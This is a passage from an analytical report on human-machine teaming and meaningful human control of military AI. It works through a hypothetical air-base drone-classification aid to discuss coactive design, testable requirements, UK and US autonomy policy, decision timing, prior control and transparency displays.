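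Wickens (2017) replied to critics of levels of automation in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of the concerns about its use in design. Three years later, Wickens and colleagues criticised the nuclear experiment. A valve in the plant had failed while the automated support kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation fails. The measure of situation awareness covered whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. There may also have been too few crews to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

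These criticisms of the experiment are serious, but evidence from professionals is still missing. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and regard the question as open. A project team can reasonably use stages and levels to describe an allocation, but it shouldn't rely on them to predict how well its operators will perform. It will have to test the allocation with those operators, including when the aid fails.

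Another response is to let the allocation change during use, which engineers call adaptive automation. The base's aid could wait for an operator to check every label in quiet periods, but only the harder ones when there are many contacts. Johnson and colleagues worked on such systems for years and found that the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when, because designers can't easily predict how a change will affect everything else. For instance, an operator who has checked every label for three hours might not notice that the aid has stopped waiting for checks on the easy ones.

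### How people and the AI depend on each other

An allocation table shows who does what but very little about how people and machines coordinate. Coactive design, a method Johnson and colleagues developed for people working with robots, addresses that coordination. Its central idea is interdependence, meaning the relationships that people and machines use to manage their reliance on each other in a shared activity.

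Some of this reliance is *hard*, because one party can't do the task without the other. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with a heavier load. Other reliance is *soft*, because each party could manage alone but would do better with help. A worker could find out alone that it has started to rain, but a colleague's warning saves time. Johnson and colleagues think that good use of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, although they present this as an observation, not a measured result.

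Help also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles also needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, the base's aid saves the operator from identifying every contact from scratch, but the operator now needs to know which labels to double-check.

The method has three parts. Designers identify the dependencies, choose mechanisms to support them, and check what each mechanism does to the rest of the system. The main tool for the first part is an interdependence analysis table. Its rows list the subtasks and the knowledge, skills or abilities that each one requires. Its columns list the possible arrangements, each with one party performing the subtask and the others in support. Designers then colour each cell:

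| Colour | For the party doing the task | For a party in support |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Help is necessary |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

For the subtask "identify the contact", the aid would be yellow as performer, because it sometimes misidentifies contacts. The operator would be yellow in support, because they could catch some of those errors. The team should also fill in the reverse arrangement, in which the operator identifies the contact and the aid supports. That arrangement might suit the hours when few contacts appear, and it would keep the operator in practice.

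Each dependency the designers decide to support must then pass three tests. *Observability* means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's status and about the task. The base's operator must be able to see the camera picture and the positions of friendly drones as well as the label. *Predictability* means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. The operator should know in advance, for example, that the aid does badly with birds at dusk and when it might revise a label. *Directability* means each party can influence what the other does. If the operator changes a label to "not hostile", the change has to reach the duty officer's screen and the jammer's target list, and the aid must not immediately change it back.

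Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen dependency, and they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. At the base, a screen that displayed every sensor reading behind every label would technically make the aid observable, but the operator would have no time to read it.

An earlier robot by Terrence Fong shows that a simple design can be enough. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always determine whether it could drive through one. When it couldn't, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The person could see the obstacle (observability), the robot asked before going on (predictability), and the answer changed its route (directability). If no answer came in time, the robot made the choice itself. A similar timeout rule at the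 base would need much more thought, because the team would have to decide what happens to a drone whose label nobody has checked.

The main evidence for the method comes from a 2013 robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Twenty-six teams had to operate a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a half-second delay. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. DARPA limited data transmission to encourage the teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson and colleagues belonged to a team that accepted the penalty for sending more data and built its system around cooperation between the operator and the robot. The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

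The team's attempts to automate grasping the hose are more instructive than its score. The members recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The replay kept failing because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a proper grip, and automation had removed the operator's chance to check. Letting the operator step through the actions and watch helped, but any failure still meant starting again. The version that worked was a script that showed the operator the next action and let them change, repeat or skip it. In the five contest runs of the hose task, the operator used an average of ten of these scripts per run and intervened in half of them. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

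The developers of coactive design reported on their own entry, and a contest can't separate the effect of a design method from the effect of good programmers. The robot also had to deal with mud and a garden hose, while the base faces people who will try to deceive its sensors. Still, the hose episode shows fairly directly that automating a step can remove a check nobody had listed as a task. A team should look for the same problem whenever a supplier offers to automate "just the easy part".

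### Looking for failures before the design is fixed

Coactive design helps a team decide what support people and machines should give each other. In a 2025 paper from the British engineering consultancy Synoptix, Larwood and colleagues analyse how each of these exchanges could go wrong. They want project teams to do this during design, when changes are still cheap.

Analysts start with an activity diagram that gives the person and the machine separate lanes. Each lane follows a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the two cycles may run at very different speeds. Analysts mark every point where an action in one lane feeds into the other. They apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

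The list covers both sides of the exchange. On the human side, analysts compare how designers meant people to use an output with how people might really use it, including misuse and disuse. On the machine side, they work through six properties:

| Property | What analysts check | Possible failure at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is acceptable | The aid labels a hostile drone harmless |
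| Bias | Whether the errors have a pattern | Most errors involve one model of drone |
| Variability | Whether the same input gives the same output | Replaying a recording produces a different label |
| Stability | Whether a small change in input causes a large change in output | The label flips each time the drone turns |
| Uncertainty | How the system handles and reports confidence | A guess looks the same on screen as a near-certainty |
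| Robustness | Whether performance falls gradually in unfamiliar conditions | The aid becomes useless in heavy snow |

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control aid that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They drew on a real incident from December 2023, in which a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure they examine is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Tracing it backwards, they find that it could be caused by unusual data at the edge of what the system can handle, or by a landing order that keeps changing in response to small changes in input. Tracing it forwards, they find that a controller who meets this problem repeatedly may begin to ignore the aid, or may start accepting its recommendations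 without understanding them.

Their suggested remedies include warning the user when conditions approach the system's limits, training people to calibrate their trust, and monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. They acknowledge that a system may have difficulty detecting its own limits.

The paper contains no trial, so it doesn't show whether analysts using the method find more problems than they would in an ordinary safety workshop. Larwood and colleagues present the method as an addition to established safety and human factors methods and say the list isn't exhaustive. It looks quick to try. The base's project team could go through the table above in an afternoon, before there was any software to test, and add its findings to the HFI register.

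### Writing requirements that someone can test

Human factors research often fails to reach engineers in a form they can use. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues found that military acquisition programmes weren't systematically applying what researchers had learned about people and automation. So they rewrote the findings as requirements, which engineers already have to deal with.

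The MITRE guide, by McDermott and colleagues, organises results from a 2016 and 2017 literature search under ten themes: observability, predictability, directability, directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, common ground, calibrated trust, the design process, and information presentation. Each project team adapts the guide's general requirements using what it has learned from its own users. For the base, a general requirement about observability could become "the display shall show which sensors contributed to each label".

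The guide can help a team avoid missing a whole topic, but it predates current language models and agents. Its requirements, like the generic ones in Defence Standard 00-251, are not testable until the team adds a number from its own task.

At the base, the number should start from the harm that an uncorrected error could do. The aid can call a hostile drone harmless, in which case the drone may reach the base. It can also call a harmless drone hostile, and the duty officer may then shoot down a friendly aircraft. The number of errors that get through is the number the aid makes multiplied by the share that operators miss. If the commander will accept one uncorrected error for every ten that the aid makes, operators have to catch nine in ten. The requirement then reads:

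*Trained operators shall correct at least 90% of the aid's misclassifications in the time available.*

The 90% figure is the commander's judgement about acceptable risk, and no task analysis could have produced it. It also does not cover how many mistakes the aid makes in the first place, so the team needs a separate requirement for the aid's accuracy.

The sentence still leaves room for a supplier to pass the test with a poor system. The team should close at least four gaps:

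- "Correct" has to mean that the right label reaches the duty officer. It isn't enough for the operator to feel doubtful about the wrong one.
- "The time available" has to end while a response can still work, which depends on how far away the radar detects a drone and how fast the drone flies.
- The 90% must apply separately to each kind of error. Otherwise operators could reach it by correcting a large number of false alarms while missing every hostile drone labelled harmless.
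- The team has to limit how many correct labels the operators change. An operator who reversed every label would correct all of the aid's errors and ruin all of its good work.

The test should match the context of use, and it has to include enough misclassifications to measure a rate of 90%. Ordinary shifts with 10 hostile contacts each will produce those misclassifications only slowly.

Operators' ability to correct errors also depends on meeting the requirements from the interdependence analysis. Operators can't correct a label without seeing the camera picture, and a correction is useless if it doesn't reach the jammer. If operators in an early trial catch only 60% of the errors, the team should check whether the operators had the information they needed before adding training. If the operators ran out of time, the team has to return to the allocation and either reduce the number of labels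 each operator handles or add a second operator.

### Teammate or tool

Many of these methods come from researchers who want machines to work as teammates. Others think that designers should drop the idea.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman doubts that designers can deliver the perfect assistant that the word "teammate" suggests, and expects users to feel misled when the system falls short. According to the National Academies, he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. Designers can still make such a system helpful in ways other than imitating a colleague.

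The National Academies committee sees merit in this but still favours teaming. Its definition requires team members to depend on each other and be able to act with some independence, so a soldier's gun, helmet and map don't count but an AI could. Thinking of an AI as a team member encourages designers to provide for mutual support, backup and adaptation to changing demands. The committee expects the need for coordination to grow as AI becomes more capable. It also rejects the idea that team members must have equal authority or responsibility.

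The committee points out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member doesn't have to be human. This addresses the definition of a team member, but not Shneiderman's worry about expectations. Unlike an animal, an AI can write like a well-informed officer, which encourages users to assume it has an officer's judgement. The committee's case also rests largely on research into human teams, rather than trials that compare a system presented as a teammate with the same system presented as a tool.

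Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) raise a different, political objection in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They argue that the phrase "human-machine teaming" reassures people that humans will control AI in targeting, while the research done under that heading requires more autonomous machines, because a machine has to act with some independence to count as a partner. In their view, teaming helps to legitimise further automation of weapons. They also find ambitions that go well beyond coordination. For example, a 2020 call sought ways to estimate users' emotions from head-mounted cameras, with the stated aim of improving teaming, although such cameras don't show the user's face.

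Widder and colleagues chose documents for close reading and describe their analysis as indicative, so it can't show how common these ambitions are. Calls for proposals also show what officials hoped to fund, which may differ from what operators eventually receive. But the criticism applies when someone in a project meeting answers a concern about control with the familiar assurance that the human and the AI will work as a team. That assurance doesn't address the concern until someone specifies what the person can see, predict and change.

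Calling an AI a tool can also be misleading. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats agency in human-machine systems as arising from the interaction between people and AI, so an analyst can't understand it by looking at either one alone. The duty officer at the base may feel free to choose a response, yet the aid's label has already shaped that choice. A team that thinks of the aid as a simple tool might never examine this effect.

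For the base, the dispute matters more to the display's wording and the training than to the analysis. The interdependence table would produce much the same requirements whether the team called the aid a tool or a teammate, because the operator and the aid depend on each other either way. The tool metaphor seems safer for the display and the training. "Radar and camera match a known attack drone" gives the operator something to check, while "I'm confident this one is hostile" mainly invites the operator to trust the aid as if it were a colleague.

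## Deciding what human control the system needs

At the air base, the allocation leaves the decision to jam a drone or shoot it down with the duty officer. The project team still has to make sure the officer can really make that decision. Policy sets the standard in only a phrase or two, so the team has to settle who may authorise a response, who may veto, pause or stop one, what those people need to know, how long they have, and who answers for the outcome.

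### The British and American formulas

The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposes AI-enabled weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, examines how a project could put that idea into practice. The paper is research, not ministry policy. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to differ between, say, a gun that shoots down missiles and a tool that suggests targets to a planner. "Throughout their lifecycle" means that choices by designers, testers and commanders count as human involvement, as do the operator's actions when the system is in use.

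The American standard, set out in DoD Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets without an operator once someone has switched it on. A person still selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon.

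The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* never defines "appropriate", as Wondrasek (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog. The directive is more specific about controls. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

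The two formulas differ most in scope. The British approach covers AI-enabled systems in general, including software that only advises. The American directive applies to weapons, but much of the AI that now shapes strikes is used earlier, when analysts choose targets. The British position also rules something out, at least in principle, whereas the American directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for its 2023 revision (Breaking Defense, 2023).

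The base's project team could not use either formula to determine whether 20 seconds is enough for the duty officer. One researcher quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says that such ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". A more innocent reason is that no single figure could suit both a ship's missile defences and a week of planning. But a vague policy makes it easy for a project team to declare that it complies without measuring anything.

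### The American rules in late 2026

The 2023 edition of the directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but on 8 September Wondrasek still described the rewrite as something the president had ordered, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued a new text since. A team working to the directive should check which edition applies and name it in the contract.

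The content of the update is also disputed. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because that software may soon make the lethal decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update.

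Critics fear that the standard will weaken. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon AI memo from January "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement. Human Rights Watch campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, and a memo is not a revised directive. Still, a supplier that received both the memo and the directive could reasonably ask which one to follow.

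Separately, Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which guides how US forces choose and strike targets, in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays the report and says the new version opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The new text is not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

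In a fuller account of the Bloomberg report, Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and describes this as a step beyond keeping a human in the loop. Monitoring is weaker than control, since someone can monitor a system without the time or authority to change what it does. The quotation also doesn't specify the actions, which could range from pointing a camera to launching a missile. Wondrasek takes it to mean that AI will initiate strikes while a commander holds a veto, which may be right, but the quoted words don't establish it.

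The doctrine reportedly also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A project team can take this as a sign that American commanders will ask for more systems that act while a person watches, but a second-hand phrase from an unpublished document does not justify removing an approval step.

### From six conditions to design decisions

Boardman and McNeish build on four years of work by a NATO research group, which describes human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system. The choice might bring about an effect that people want or prevent one that they don't. Control in this sense has six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

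- **Freedom of choice:** the person can choose among all the possible courses of action.
- **Influence:** the person can change what the system does, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand.
- **Time:** the person can take in the information, decide and act before it is too late.
- **Understanding of the situation:** the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
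- **Understanding of the system:** the person knows what state the system is in, where its information came from and why it makes a recommendation.
- **Prediction:** the person can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances.

The NATO group drafted example requirements for each dimension. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. The drafts are useful as a checklist, but each project has to replace the bracketed text with a measurable figure, or the requirement will be too vague to test.

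For the base, it helps to write down each power separately, because different people may hold them and each expires at a different moment:

| Power | Who holds it | What they need to know | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise use of the aid for a shift | Base commander | Planned friendly flights, nearby civilians, conditions in which the aid does badly | When the shift starts |
| Order jamming or shooting | Duty officer | The checked label and the evidence for it, positions of friendly drones, what debris could hit | When a response would come too late |
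| Veto a response | Operator or duty officer | Any sign that the contact is harmless | When jamming or firing starts |
| Pause the link from the aid to the jammer | Operator or duty officer | Signs of a fault, such as several friendly drones labelled hostile | Never |
| Stop a response under way | Duty officer | Whether the drone has turned away or proved friendly | For shooting, at the shot; for jamming, when the drone is down |

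The table raises some awkward questions. If the operator can veto a response but the duty officer outranks them, the team has to specify whose decision prevails when they disagree. Pausing the link leaves the base to defend itself manually, so the crew needs a rehearsed procedure for doing that. A stop button for the gun is little use once the gun has fired, so most of the control over shooting has to come earlier than the control over jamming.

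### How many seconds a person gets

Suppose the radar detects a drone 3 km away, flying straight at the base at 50 metres a second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. The aid takes 10 seconds to classify it and the defensive response takes 15 seconds to work, which leaves 35 seconds for people. If two drones appear together and one person must handle both, that person has 17.5 seconds for each.

Small changes in the situation matter a lot, because the machine's 25 seconds stay the same while the total shrinks:

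| Situation | Time available | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, detected at 3 km, flying at 50 m/s | 60 s | 35 s |
| Two such drones at once | 60 s | 17.5 s each |
| One drone that the base must stop 500 m away | 50 s | 25 s |
| One drone, detected at 2 km | 40 s | 15 s |
| One drone flying at 75 m/s | 40 s | 15 s |

At this base, two people also have to share the remaining time, because the operator checks the label before the duty officer chooses a response. With one drone, they could take 17.5 seconds each. With two drones, the operator can check the second while the officer decides about the first, which gives each of them just under 12 seconds per drone if passing the information on takes no time.

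The weapons can also be a bottleneck. If the base has one jammer that jams one drone at a time, three drones arriving together need 45 seconds of jamming, so the officer has to decide about the first one within five seconds of seeing its label.

With these figures the team can replace the square brackets, and might require a checked label to reach the duty officer at least 15 seconds before the last moment a response can work. The system would meet this requirement for one drone but not for two. The 15 seconds is a guess until real officers have tried it, but a trial could at least show that it is wrong.

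Detecting drones 500 metres further out adds 10 seconds to the time available. The display could also show the radar track and camera picture as soon as the radar detects something, so that the operator can start thinking during the 10 seconds the aid takes to produce a label. A second operator would help with the label checks but would not relieve an overloaded duty officer.

The team also has to specify what happens if nobody decides in time. If the system waits for an order, an overloaded officer will let a hostile drone through. If it acts unless someone objects, it could shoot down one of the base's own aircraft before the officer can stop it. The base commander might accept automatic jamming but not automatic shooting, because people may be able to recover a jammed drone. If the commander doesn't decide what harm is acceptable, a programmer will do so by choosing a default setting.

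### Whether a final approval is enough

A common reassurance about military AI is that a human always gives the final approval. This rule has some value because the last person to decide has the most recent information and can stop a bad attack even when everyone before them has made a mistake. It is also easy to audit, since the system can log who gave approval and when.

The log shows only that somebody pressed the button. When two drones approach the base, the duty officer has less than 12 seconds for each and has to trust that the operator really checked. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the officer can't easily ask for another camera angle or choose jamming over shooting. An officer who doesn't know that the aid confuses birds with drones at dusk has no particular reason to hesitate. The officer formally has full authority, but most of the six conditions are in doubt.

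Boardman and McNeish describe this as *nominal* human control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no real influence. The person can then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a fault in the system's design much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on the motorway. The driver is formally in charge from that moment but has no chance to avoid the accident that follows.

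Witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may drive human decisions, even with tight guardrails.

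Time pressure doesn't always come from the enemy. In Gaza, Israeli operators reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve each target from an AI system called Lavender, according to Wondrasek. That is close to the base's 17.5 seconds, but the base's limit comes from the speed of an incoming drone, while an army working through a list of targets can usually choose to take longer. Wondrasek also reports Eli Talbert's proposal to slow down the irreversible steps, for example by requiring a one-sentence reason for each approval and barring the analyst who finds a target from authorising the attack. There would be no time to write that sentence while a drone covers its last kilometre, but it looks quite feasible for most planned strikes.

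So a final approval is worth having where the person could realistically have refused. The team can check this by asking what the officer would have needed to see in order to say no, and whether it would have reached the screen in time. (Why people approve errors that they had time to catch is a separate problem.)

### Setting limits in advance

When people have too little time to exercise control at the end, they can do so earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO distinguish *real-time control*, at the moment a difficult choice arises, from *prior control*, before it does. Real-time control benefits from up-to-date information but may leave no time to think. Prior control gives people longer to deliberate, but they know less about the circumstances in which the machine will act. The researchers expect it will work best to settle as much as possible beforehand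 and keep real-time control for last-minute changes.

They describe such arrangements with *team design patterns*, which are reusable outlines of who does which part of a task and when. In these patterns they separate ordinary tasks from moral ones, which involve decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. They think people must make all the moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision people have already made.

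One pattern has the machine do the routine work until a person takes over. In their example, a drone surveys an area by itself, flying low as the operation plan directs:

1. The drone flies its route and films, which the plan treats as a task with no moral choice in it.
2. A person watches for anything that changes this.
3. Civilians appear in the video, and the person notices them.
4. The person takes over the decision about height. Flying low gives a more thorough search, while flying higher protects the civilians' privacy.
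5. The person either keeps the drone low or sends it higher.

The pattern depends on the third step, which requires someone who is watching, recognises the civilians and knows enough about the mission to weigh the two values. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore say that a team using the pattern must also specify the conditions for the handover, including whether the person is available and aware of the situation. At the base, much of the 35 seconds would be gone before the person taking over had decided anything.

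In another pattern, a person makes the moral decision before the flight by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. Nobody has to take over in a hurry, but the drone has to recognise civilians reliably, and nobody will be there to make an exception if the search turns out to be urgent. A further variant combines limits set beforehand with a human decision at the last moment, and is probably the closest match for the base.

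Armed forces already use prior limits in some air defences. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system made by Thales, can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Navies use this mode only in a well-defined context, on open water against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The base commander could set comparable limits:

- **Place:** the aid may trigger jamming only inside a marked zone that excludes the nearby village.
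- **Time:** it may do so only between 01:00 and 05:00, when no friendly flights are planned.
- **Target type:** it may act only against specified models of attack drone.
- **Action:** it may jam, but only the duty officer can order shooting.

Anything outside the limits goes to a person, who now has fewer contacts to deal with and so more time for each.

Whether people have made the decision themselves depends on how precisely they describe the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose, a mine that explodes when it recognises a particular ship's sound, and an uncrewed vessel told to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo carries out a human decision, while the vessel seems to make its own. The researchers see no sharp boundary between the two and leave difficult cases to expert judgement. For the base, the instruction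 "jam this model of drone inside this zone" is much closer to the torpedo than "jam hostile contacts" is.

There is slight evidence that soldiers would accept prior control. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers into a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robot dogs. Several said that human control mattered but shouldn't mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers concluded that prior control could reduce the communication load, and added a requirement for better awareness of the robots' location and activity. The trial recorded how control felt to the soldiers at an early stage of design, so it can't show whether prior control leads to better decisions.

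### Who answers for a limit set last week

The main objection to prior control is that it dilutes responsibility. In a hypothetical case, at 02:00 the aid jams a drone carrying medicine to a hospital, and the drone crashes into a house. The commander set the hours without knowing about the flight, the planner never received the hospital's schedule, and the supplier's software misclassified the drone as an attack model. The duty officer only watched, and each of the four can plausibly blame someone else.

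Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The problem is older than AI. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack. More autonomy shifts some of the responsibility towards developers. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers have a responsibility for the actions of any AI system they create. The law of armed conflict, meanwhile, makes commanders responsible for minimising harm to civilians, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

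The objection is a strong one against limits that nobody owns. It is weaker against the general idea, because a single approval at the end only makes responsibility look clear. Blaming an officer who had 12 seconds wouldn't have got the hospital's schedule to the base. A better remedy is to record who is responsible for each decision over the system's life. The stages that Boardman and McNeish describe provide a structure for this:

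- **Law and policy:** ministers and senior officers determine which uses are acceptable at all.
- **Design:** the project team and supplier decide what people can see and change, and treat loss of human control as a risk to manage.
- **Testing:** evaluators check whether people have appropriate control in the full range of intended uses.
- **Training and mission planning:** commanders set limits for a particular place and threat, and prepare operators to work within them.
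- **Use:** operators and commanders intervene where they can, and otherwise rely on the limits.
- **Review:** the unit examines how people used the system as well as how the machine performed, and reports any loss of control.

At the base, each limit could carry the name of the person who set it, a reason and an expiry time. The commander would then have to renew the 01:00 to 05:00 window every night, and would see the latest flight schedule each time. This would give an investigator somewhere to start, though dividing blame among several people would still be difficult.

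Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that their approach leaves two problems open. People may control each system separately and still lose control when several interact, for instance if a neighbouring unit's aid starts sending its own labels to the base's jammer. Conditions may also change so quickly that commanders have to reassess the right level of control during an operation, which Boardman and McNeish expect to be challenging. They call for considerable further work on specific methods, so a project team will have to devise much of its own procedure.

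### The military case for speed

Armed forces have practical reasons for wanting machines to act with less supervision. Van Diggelen and colleagues point to jammed radio links, a shortage of operators, and events that move too fast for a person to steer the response. CSIS calculates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, counting the pilot, the sensor operator, the engineer and the commander. An army that wants to use thousands of drones at once can't staff them all that way. The base needs speed to defend itself. If 20 drones arrive together, requiring a separate human decision for each one would let most of them through.

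The 2023 edition of US Directive 3000.09 exempts certain supervised weapons from its special senior-level review when they defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people.

Speed also matters in choosing targets. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they didn't have enough analysts. He favours using AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can. That is a good argument for automating the search, but it doesn't show that the decision afterwards should also be quick. The time saved could go to the person who has to judge the result.

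If an upgrade cuts the time the base takes to classify a drone from 10 seconds to four, the team can give the duty officer six more seconds to decide or jam each drone six seconds sooner. Jamming sooner will look better in a demonstration, so the officer will probably get the extra time only if the requirements already reserve a minimum time for human judgement.

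## Designing displays and explanations that support calibrated trust

Extra seconds help the duty officer only if the screen provides information to judge with. If the air base's aid showed only "hostile, 90%" beside a moving dot, an operator could agree, or disagree on a hunch. A display that supports calibrated trust has to do better, because trust is useful here only if it changes what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a behavioural test, which is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

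To do that for a single label, the base's operator needs to see four things:

- **Source and age:** which sensors produced the label, and when they last saw the contact.
- **Confidence:** how likely the label is to be right, on a scale the operator has learned to read.
- **Tested range:** whether tonight's conditions resemble the ones in which the team tested the aid.
- **Alternatives:** what else the contact could be. "Attack drone, possibly a survey quadcopter" tells the operator what to look for in the camera picture.

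### The transparency model, level by level

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model for organising this kind of information. It applies the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) to the operator's picture of the machine. An "agent" in this research is any software or robot that acts with some independence.

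| Level | What the display shows | Example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and plan | "Tracking contact 14. Proposed label: hostile." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Speed and outline match a known attack drone. No friendly flight plan matches." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Reaches the fence in 40 seconds. Outline unclear because of dust." |

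The levels are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the expected result. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. Leaving out Level 2 looks risky for the base, because that level contains most of what an operator could check against the camera.

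*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) updates the model by adding information that flows from the person to the machine. Suppose a planning tool avoids a road because of a reported roadblock, but the operator knows from a newer intelligence report that the roadblock has gone. The operator can tell the tool to ignore the roadblock only if the display shows that it was the reason for avoiding the road.

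### Two experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, used the model to design a display for someone directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as second choice. College students completed three blocks of eight missions, and Plan A was the wrong choice in three missions of each block. One block showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the third added both reasons and uncertainty, such as doubt about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

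*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment with 131 undergraduates. Each completed 200 missions and had up to 25 seconds on each to choose between two vehicles. An automated aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. The "low transparency" display showed how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel use and the risk of being discovered. The "high transparency" display added graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle, including the effect of factors such as rain.

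The table compares the plainest and fullest displays in each experiment. The 2016 percentages come from Bhaskara, with the starting figures calculated from the increases.

| Measure | 2016 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 76% → 89% | 86% → 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 55% → 81% | 72% → 73% (no reliable difference) |
| Time to decide | No reliable difference | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds (correct decisions only) |
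| Workload, as rated by participants | No reliable difference | 4.5 → 4.2 on a ten-point scale |

Both fuller displays helped people accept good advice, and neither slowed them down. The results differ on rejecting bad advice, which matters most at the base. One likely reason is that the two experiments involved different kinds of mistakes. In the 2016 experiment, the reasons on the screen were always accurate, but the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent, which the students had received separately. In the 2024 experiment, the explanation itself was wrong. A graph might leave out the rain or give it the wrong value, and the students had to notice by checking it against the map. A drone classifier that mistakes a bird for a drone is closer to the 2024 experiment, because the evidence it displays will probably contain the same mistake as the label. The 2016 experiment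 also gave each student only three wrong recommendations per display, which is little data for estimating a rejection rate.

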